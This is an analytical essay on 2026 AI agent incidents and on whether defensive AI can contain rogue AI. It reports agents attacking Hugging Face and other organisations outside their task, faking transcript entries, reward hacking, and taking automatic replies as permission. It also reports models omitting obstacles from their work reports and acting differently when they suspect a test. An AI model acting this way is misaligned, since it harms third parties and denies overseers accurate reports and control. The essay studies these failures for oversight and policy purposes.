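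OpenAI now requires AI monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Someone who had never run a model might have recommended such rules, because hospitals and power stations need them too.

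### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, another safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

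OpenAI and METR also emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a primary cause, though it also mentions their reasoning about the scoring program. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. If METR is right, locking away the answers would not have been enough to prevent the attack. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits METR's explanation, though many agents continued after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

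METR also found that some agents had worked out how to fake entries in the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained fake entries, all of them small experiments. An auditor who receives a transcript from a company therefore can't simply assume that it is accurate.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Both sides agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the model that had led the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this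 selection, it supplied a much fuller set of 1,196. Because most transcripts were extremely long, the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that they probably made mistakes nobody caught.

METR received no payment other than about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission is useful because any outside investigator who depends on a company's invitation has the same reason to avoid offending it.

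### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. The check began two days later, on 23 July, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left an internet connection open. The models had been told they had no internet access, but because the connection was open, they didn't need to break out of anything. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 systems installed it.

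In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had mistaken its real targets for part of a simulation. It later said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. It now thinks that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and was willing to risk harm to finish the task. To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

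In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It admits that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### Insiders' foresight

These incidents are evidence against the assumption that people who run AI systems will notice the important dangers first. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that led to its agents. Anthropic overlooked its January incident for about seven months. All four of Anthropic's cases came to light after something an outsider did. Three followed OpenAI's announcement, and the fourth was found because METR needed data.

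People could foresee the general problem without running a commercial service. Researchers have long known that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, which they call reward hacking. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. But outsiders can't claim to have predicted the details. On Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, one of METR's investigators called the Hugging Face attack "an absolutely wild incident."

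We should also be careful about judging insiders by their failures alone. These cases don't show how often experienced staff succeed, because a company that stops an incident early may have nothing to announce. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and was finding ways to earn rewards dishonestly. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

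Without the company's records, an academic could hardly have learned any of this or run the experiment that Anthropic carried out after the incidents. Researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated security tests. It tried to escape and attack other systems, while the version without this training and several of Anthropic's released models behaved less badly. The result supports the theory that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more dangerous in other situations. A university could run a smaller version, but it wouldn't have these 80 tasks, which Anthropic found by monitoring its training runs and reviewing the tasks in them.

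When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it adds to ChatGPT for ordinary customers, its measure of how readily a model would attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A laboratory test of a bare model may therefore greatly overstate the danger to customers. But it may be the right test if the company uses the bare model, as OpenAI did in July.

### Giving outsiders access

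In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents gives some idea of how such access might work. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI.

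The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models and examine their training data. That would help them find out why a model misbehaved, which METR could not establish in its six days at OpenAI.

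Even generous access is of little use to someone who doesn't know where to look. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven test runs. If we treat each run as one transcript, a researcher who took 100,000 transcripts at random from the 481 million would have about a 0.15% chance of finding any of them:

100,000 × 7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 0.0015.

The limited samples that Strauss and colleagues propose for academics would be good for estimating how often a common fault occurs, such as the insurer's misfiring filter, but would almost certainly miss a rare disaster. Anthropic's first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests that the company thought might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 36% chance of including at least one of the six. Selecting the 141,000 required knowing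 how the company ran its tests, and Anthropic still missed the set that contained the seventh run.

Outside evaluators also need operational skill. An outside partner made the mistake that exposed Anthropic's tests to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic has since asked its partners to check that a test is sealed before each run, confirm that its tasks have solutions, and tell the model explicitly what it may not do. The experience objection is fair when used this way, to point out what outsiders need to learn.

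Government testers already work with company engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits American and British government teams with materially improving the company's security. But a company can stop inviting evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which could make evaluators less dependent on company invitations if auditors can choose their own questions. An auditor who sees only documents the company has selected would have much the same problem as METR had with its first 285 transcripts. Auditors also need people who understand the records, many of whom have worked for the companies.

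Strauss and colleagues observe that AI experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, but they found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the two groups. Staff exchanges could produce more. An academic who spends a year on an incident team would learn why on-call staff sometimes let a suspicious test continue, and an engineer who spends a year with a regulator would learn what makes a reporting rule enforceable. For others to benefit, the exchange contracts would have to let participants publish what they learned after they return.

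## The argument that good AI will prevent bad AI

Outside evaluators can warn about a dangerous AI system only if they notice the danger in time. People who expect good AI systems to stop dangerous ones worry less about what evaluators miss, but they disagree about which systems would do this and who should have them.

### LeCun's police and OpenAI's many AIs

LeCun made his version of the argument in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell illustrated instrumental convergence with a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, its best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguards, and that they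 could add new safeguards when they saw bad behaviour. He mentioned a machine designed to neutralise an evil one last, as a fallback.

Zador suggested "protector robots" whose only purpose would be to stop other robots from killing people. Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying" and said he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took this to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that defensive systems would be "akin to the police" rather than the military, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

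LeCun expected the defender to win every time because he believed specialised machines always beat general ones. A dedicated chess program easily defeats a chatbot at chess, but a rogue AI could choose a different contest. If the defender specialises in finding malicious software, the rogue AI could bribe an engineer to connect it to a network. A defender that can also deal with bribery and fraud is no longer very specialised, so LeCun's reason for expecting it to win is much weaker.

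OpenAI's founders made a different version of the argument in December 2015, when they launched the organisation as a non-profit. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used their technology. Altman replied that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the exchange. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Musk telling Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

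They concluded that OpenAI should release its work openly. Altman said that everyone would be able to use it, instead of just Google. He had already told Musk in a May 2015 email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce the email.

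In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander objected that Altman and Levy both discussed who would "use" superhuman AI, as if it were a microwave. He thought it would already be a triumph if anyone had usable control over the first such system. He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon that happens.

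Alexander also took seriously the possibility of a hard takeoff, which would leave little time in which many people owned AI systems of similar strength. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

OpenAI's founders came to share some of this worry. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. By 2023 OpenAI had stopped openly releasing its leading models as "just not wise", a phrase from the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023).

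### Zuckerberg and Buterin

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", as Time quotes him. A police force and a gang might have the same model, but the police could run a thousand copies for every one the gang runs. He concluded that open release is safer because it keeps everyone on similar models.

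In July 2025, around the time Fortune (2025) reported on the risks of open models, he became more cautious about what to release. Fortune also gave a commercial reason for caution, since rivals can copy a model that a company publishes. A company that releases less may therefore be protecting its profits as well as the public.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg defended openness again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but courts would be fairer if everyone had one. Similarly, he says that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, the same ability would help people repair their systems.

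Zuckerberg accepts that defenders need help in the near term. He wants frontier developers to give governments unfinished versions of new models, so government engineers can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems early. He is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons, because there are few precedents for judging how likely such attacks are.

On the day the essay appeared, Meta said it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

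Some of the essay's critics favor open models. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed that shared access helps protect things like voting systems from hackers who use AI, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta could expect to control something far more capable than people when AI models, including Meta's own, had already hacked other companies.

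Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a narrower proposal in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "d" stands for words such as "defensive" or "decentralised" and "acc" stands for "acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. His experience trying to keep Ethereum from depending on a few powerful groups made him worry that a balance among many AIs would be unstable. He therefore relies less than Altman did on good AIs outnumbering bad ones.

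Buterin's approach clearly favours openly releasing a tool that finds and repairs software faults, and counts against releasing a model that is mainly good at designing viruses. It gives no simple rule for open release, though, because most general-purpose models can do some of both, and someone still has to judge which use matters more.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which develops AI for robots and industry. He had long supported open release. Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reports his view that openness is safer because it encourages diversity, and that restrictions would only delay rival countries. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* reports that at a Paris technology fair in June 2026 he compared blocking an AI tool as too dangerous to medieval obscurantism.

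Yann LeCun hasn't become more worried since the incidents of 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) gives his position in October. He attributed the attack on Hugging Face to leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He considered such incidents entirely preventable and thought the agents had done exactly what people asked of them (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). He worries more that large companies will shape regulation to keep smaller competitors out.

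LeCun also told students in Paris in September that today's language models are too limited to threaten humanity, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In an earlier interview, introduced in Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, he said he didn't see these systems as dangerous because he didn't consider them intelligent. His current argument therefore relies more on good engineering and the technology's limits than on good AI stopping bad AI.

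That is a more modest position than his 2019 claim of certain victory, but it has problems too. Fortune (2023) reported that he was confident people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. The attack doesn't refute him, because OpenAI's agents had nothing like infinite power. But it began in a sandbox, and if some of the most experienced companies build bad sandboxes, we can't assume that everyone else will do better. LeCun's description of the agents as merely following instructions is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that many had noted the attack was outside their task.

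A system also does not have to be intelligent to be dangerous. LeCun made this point himself in 2019 while arguing that people could physically attack a superintelligent machine. He said that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.

### Spam filters and content moderation

Some practical experience supports the defence argument. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this supported his own side, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and was lucky to be able to change it. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a fault in use and fixing it.

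Email is a better example of AI defending people against other people's software. Google said in 2019 that Gmail's filters, which use machine learning, blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. Facebook reported that the share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it rose from 38% in early 2018 to 97% by the end of 2020.

The Facebook percentage covers only posts that the company removed. Suppose users publish 2,000 hateful posts and the company removes 100, of which its software found 97 before users reported them. The rate is 97%, but 1,900 hateful posts are still online. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported an internal estimate that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3–5% of the views of hate speech. Facebook answered that it also reduced the reach of such posts without removing them, and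 that hate speech had fallen to about five in every 10,000 views of content. All three figures can be right, since they measure different things.

These numbers are no longer current. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It limited its automated searches to illegal and severe violations and said it would usually wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. A defender can therefore do harm by being too aggressive, even when nobody has attacked it. Language models have also made it easy to word every spam message differently, which makes searching for copies of known messages less useful. Filters can use language models too, so we can't tell from this change alone who will win.

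The comparison also works well for other attacks that pass through the defender's own computers. A mail provider can inspect every message before delivery, move a wrongly blocked one back to the inbox, and learn from millions of attempts a day. A missed message usually does little harm. Defenders have none of these advantages against a rogue AI running on a stranger's computer.

High success rates are also less comforting when one failure could be catastrophic. If a defence stops each attack with a probability of 99.9%, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

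1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This means that one spam message will probably reach someone's inbox, but the same failure rate would be disastrous for attacks that could each start a pandemic.

### What "good" and "bad" mean

Writers who say that good AI will stop bad AI often define neither "good" nor "bad". A bad AI may be a criminal's tool, a system out of control, or the instrument of a powerful state or company. A good AI may be one that follows instructions, one directed by a person or organisation that wants to protect people, or one aligned with its designers or users.

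| Threat | Obedient defender | Well-owned defender | Aligned defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal's tool | Helps honest owners, but the criminal's AI may be just as obedient | The best case for the argument: a bank that wants to stop fraud directs its AI against it | Helps if its users want to stop the crime |
| A system out of control | May follow its orders badly in a situation nobody foresaw | A well-meaning owner may be unable to control the defender either | Can help if it is strong enough and has authority to act |
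| A powerful state's or company's instrument | May belong to the same state or company | Helps only if someone independent owns a comparable system | Makes matters worse if it is aligned with the state or company in question |

Altman's argument is strongest when the threat is criminals using AI. Most people don't want to commit fraud, so most AI systems that follow their owners' wishes will not commit it either. But most people's good intentions help against out-of-control AI only if most AI systems do what those people want, which Altman's comparison assumes without giving a reason.

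Zuckerberg's argument also works best against criminals, because governments usually have more computing power than gangs. That advantage becomes a problem when the government itself is the threat, because a dissident with the same model as the secret police has far less computing power to run it. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and expected authoritarian states to use open models to strengthen their hold on power.

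In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wants law enforcement to have more AI than criminals do, but he also wants the balance of power to favour individuals over institutions, which include the police. A democracy can reconcile these aims by giving the police powerful tools and using courts, elections and a free press to restrain the police. The restraint on the state then comes mainly from political institutions, and giving every citizen an AI model is no substitute for them.

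Ownership raises a similar difficulty. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in an AI-assisted article by Shimabukuro (2026), argued that if everyone's personal AI runs on Meta's computers and under its licences, Meta is distributing access rather than power. Open weights partly address this objection because users can run a downloaded model on their own machines, but Meta would still decide which models to publish.

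A balance between powerful owners could also fail to keep the peace. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television fantasy, where the ruling family splits, both sides keep their dragons, and the old balance of power collapses. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors. A fictional war proves nothing about AI, but it illustrates a gap in the lawyer example, because lawyers argue before a judge who can enforce a decision and rival states have none.

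### The premises

The argument needs five premises, whichever threat it is about:

1. The defending AI is trustworthy.
2. It does not fail together with the system it guards against, for instance because of a shared fault, meaning a weakness common to both.
3. Defence is affordable relative to attack.
4. Defenders get strong AI early enough and use it widely.
5. The defender has permission to act.

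Partial success is often enough for defenders. If half of all small shops don't install a fraud filter, the other half still benefit. But stopping a single catastrophic system may require all five premises to hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So someone could find every premise very plausible and still have good reason to want other protections.

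The first four concern what the defending system can do and whether people have it in time. The fifth is partly a legal question, which LeCun's comparison with the police raises because the law limits what officers can do to stop a crime.

### Whether the defender may act

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that powerful, well-behaved AGIs may be unable to protect the world by acceptable means from AGIs that nobody controls. In the abstract of *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he suggests that prevention might take extreme measures. People might have to stop everyone from building AGI, by force if necessary, or let a friendly AGI fight the bad ones without being able to correct it or switch it off. Or they might build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe.

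Byrnes doubts that anyone will carry out these measures successfully, because an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough would be hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use one aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. The reluctance is a particular problem for the defence argument because the most responsible owners would be the most reluctant. An out-of-control AI has no reason to wait while a conscientious company consults its lawyers about disabling another organisation's computers.

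Suppose a rogue AI copies itself to rented servers in three countries and to a hospital's computers. A software company's defensive AI finds all the copies. The company can block them from its own network and warn the hospital, the server providers and the police. But in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to other people's computers without authorisation and has no general exception for victims who strike back. Britain's Computer Misuse Act imposes similar limits. Members of the US Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have let victims of hacking pursue intruders into other networks under certain conditions, but neither became law.

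These limits are sensible because the defender could mistake a harmless program for the rogue, delete a file that the hospital needs to treat patients, or start a diplomatic crisis by entering a foreign government's network. LeCun's assurance that the defensive systems would have jurisdiction only over AI does not remove these risks. Every AI system runs on a machine that belongs to someone, so a defender that shuts down the AI may also interrupt the owner's work and read the owner's data.

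Preventing a rogue AI from appearing would require knowing who is building one. As long as training the strongest models takes huge data centres, inspectors could watch a fairly small number of sites. If small businesses could later afford the necessary computing power, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify users who attempt misuse. A company can do that when customers use a model on its servers, but it can't see what someone does with an open-weight model at home. Detecting every dangerous use of such models would require surveillance inside private computers, which would take away much of the freedom that open release is meant to protect.

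Someone also has to direct the defenders. If a company directs them, a private business will decide when to enter other people's systems. If a government does, its leaders gain a tool they could turn on opponents. Bengio worried in 2019 about AI concentrating power in a single person or organisation, and a worldwide AI police force could do that. Meta's board doesn't settle who should direct the defenders, because approving the criteria for releasing models is different from ordering a defensive system to attack one.

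If the defender directed itself, no person would hold this power, and the defender could act without waiting for approval. But nobody could correct its mistakes. In 2019, LeCun was optimistic mainly because people would be able to change a machine's objectives directly, which they can't do with other humans. They would lose that advantage with a defender that refused correction.

Supporters of the defence argument can reply that policing already works within such limits. Police need warrants, can't search every house and sometimes arrest the wrong person, yet they keep many kinds of crime at a tolerable level. They have also used court orders to remove hackers' tools from private computers. In April 2021 the FBI announced that a court had allowed it to remove hidden access points that hackers had left on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft Exchange, without asking the owners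 first, though it did not repair the fault that had let the hackers in. In a later operation with French authorities, the FBI used warrants to delete a spying program from about 4,200 American computers.

These cases show that courts can authorise a defender to enter other people's machines for a narrow purpose, though such operations might be too slow. The warrants for the second operation covered about five months, from August 2024 to January 2025, while OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in three days. Judges can approve an urgent request in hours, so an operation need not take five months, but an American warrant still gives no authority over a server in a country that refuses to cooperate.

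Governments and companies could arrange some permissions in advance. A firm that rents out servers can write into its contracts that it will stop any AI system that attacks others, and a hospital can agree that a security company may isolate infected machines immediately. A court could review the action the next day. Such agreements would cover a lot of computing power, because a few large firms own many of the biggest data centres. People who run AI on their own machines could still refuse to sign.

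The comparison with policing is weakest when a single failure would be irreversible. Police forces learn from crimes they failed to prevent, and legislators often give them more powers after a shocking case. If Shah is right that AI systems will fail in lesser ways before they fail catastrophically, governments may have time to give AI defenders more powers in the same way. But if people can't recover from the first failure large enough to change the law, those powers will come too late.

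## Whether the defending AI can be trusted

Giving the defending AI permission to act is of little use if it doesn't do what the people giving permission intended. The defence argument assumes that this AI is trustworthy and that it will not fail together with the system it guards against.

### The circularity charge

Critics say the argument is circular. Its supporters say we needn't worry much about AI systems that escape control, because reliable AI systems will stop them. But if nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliable, the defence depends on solving the problem it is supposed to make less urgent. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short explainer that names LeCun as a supporter of defensive AI, says the plan has some promise. The first condition it gives is that people learn to align the defending AI, which it says they can't yet do.

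In 2024, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* made the same complaint about the idea that good AIs will win because there are more good people. Bengio doubts that an owner's goodwill is enough to make an AI behave well. People can give an AI a goal, but they can only approximately describe what it must not do along the way. If the goal is hard to reach within those limits, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and may find one that respects the wording of the limits but not their purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. A charity that tells its AI to raise as much money as the law allows could end up with a legal scheme that frightens elderly donors into giving.

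The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who uses the defence argument to show that we don't need alignment research. It has less force against someone worried about fraud, since a bank's filter only has to do what the bank wants. It also has less force if one careful developer learns to build reliable AI while ten careless ones don't bother, because using the reliable system to protect people from the other ten isn't circular. But the careful developer may have to give up speed or ability to make its system safe, which AISafety.info calls an alignment tax, so its defender could be weaker than the systems it has to stop.

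A defender doesn't have to be perfect either. It is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes:

a × q × L > f × M,

where a is the yearly chance of a serious attack, q the chance that the defender stops it, L the loss if it doesn't, f the yearly chance that the defender itself goes badly wrong, and M the damage it then does. Suppose a hospital has a 20% chance of an attack that would cost £5 million, and the defender would stop half of such attacks. The defender saves £500,000 a year on average. Even if it had a 1% chance of going badly wrong each year, it would be worth having as long as the damage stayed below £50 million.

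The hospital can therefore tolerate a fairly unreliable defender by limiting what it can damage. Nobody can do the same with a superintelligent defender that has access to every network. M could then include most of what people care about, and no test could show that f was small enough.

### How current systems behave

No developer sets out to build an AI that attacks strangers, so the behaviour of current models is some evidence about how far developers' good intentions determine what an AI does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the results in September 2026. AISI tested the model in a simulation before its release and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested,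 putting malicious code into software that other programmers rely on. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside them. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, it often asked first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

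These attacks reached no real system, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them. AISI also warns that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. But models have done similar things outside simulations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. AISI says some were directed at real people and organisations.

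In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one warning per 1,600 tasks.

Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better across a wide range of work and worse in the situation that AISI designed. But AISI's situation, a security job with tempting targets nearby, is closer to a defender's daily work. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

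Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

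Anthropic's latest results look better. The company tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, on over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, as it had for Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised that estimate from "very low" to "low" in September, because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain.

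However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from a separate audit, Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer.

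This is a reasonable complaint, but some arithmetic suggests that the improvement is at least partly real. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and always behaved well in those. Its rate of bad behaviour in the others would be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below 39%. To hide a true rate of 39%, it would have had to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios. We can't rule that out, since a weakened sandbox looks suspicious, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

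### Narrow defenders

Supporters of defensive AI can answer the circularity charge by arguing that a defending AI with a single task and limited access might be trustworthy without sharing human values. They can compare it to a smoke alarm, which has one task and can't do much except make a noise, so its owner only needs to know how often it misses a fire and how often it goes off for no reason.

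A vulnerability scanner comes close to this. It reads a program's code and lists weaknesses that an attacker could use, and programmers decide what to repair. If it reports a fault that isn't there, they lose some time. They don't have to take the list on trust, because they can check everything on it. They can't check what the scanner left out, though, so one that tended to omit problems could give them false confidence. Even then, they would usually be no worse off than without a scanner, as long as they kept up their other checks.

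Today's scanners are general models that people restrict to a narrow task. Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to businesses for this purpose, runs on Mythos 5.2, a general model that can also attack software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accordingly separates two routes to severe harm that OpenAI has to block: criminals using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. So the limits on a scanner have to come from the computer it runs on. If the scanner has no network connection and can't write to any file except its report, it needs very little alignment. AISI's results suggest that an instruction alone will sometimes fail to keep a scanner within its task. A badly built sandbox will sometimes fail too, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

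An autonomous responder is much harder to keep narrow. Its job is to detect an attack in progress and stop it, perhaps by disconnecting computers, blocking accounts or cancelling passwords. It needs the power to interrupt the hospital's work, and it is useful largely because it doesn't wait for a person. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two US Federal Reserve researchers, illustrates why speed matters with the example of a trading program that starts to misbehave and will break its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. The paper's formula gives a detection delay of about 3.5 seconds for a monitor that checks ten times a second, and more than 17 minutes for one that checks every 30 seconds.

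The obvious way to limit the responder is to let it do only things that people can undo. Nagaraj and Lee's model supports this. A monitoring system that reacts quickly enough can keep reversible harm within limits, but it does nothing about an irreversible act that is over in an instant. If such acts occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−λT),

however many monitors are watching. With a rate of 1% a month, that comes to about 11% over a year. The only remedy in the model is to take away the AI's ability to perform the act. This result follows largely from the assumption that the act takes no time and that monitoring doesn't affect how often it occurs. If every deletion of hospital records had to wait an hour, a person could cancel it, and the result would no longer apply.

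So the hospital might let the responder disconnect a computer but not erase one. This works well for a receptionist's laptop but badly for a machine that controls a patient's medication, because the hospital can reconnect the machine but may not be able to undo the harm to the patient. Someone has to keep an accurate list of which machines are safe to disconnect. An attacker could also fake an intrusion so that the responder shuts down the emergency department, which would be an easy way to harm the hospital without getting past its defences.

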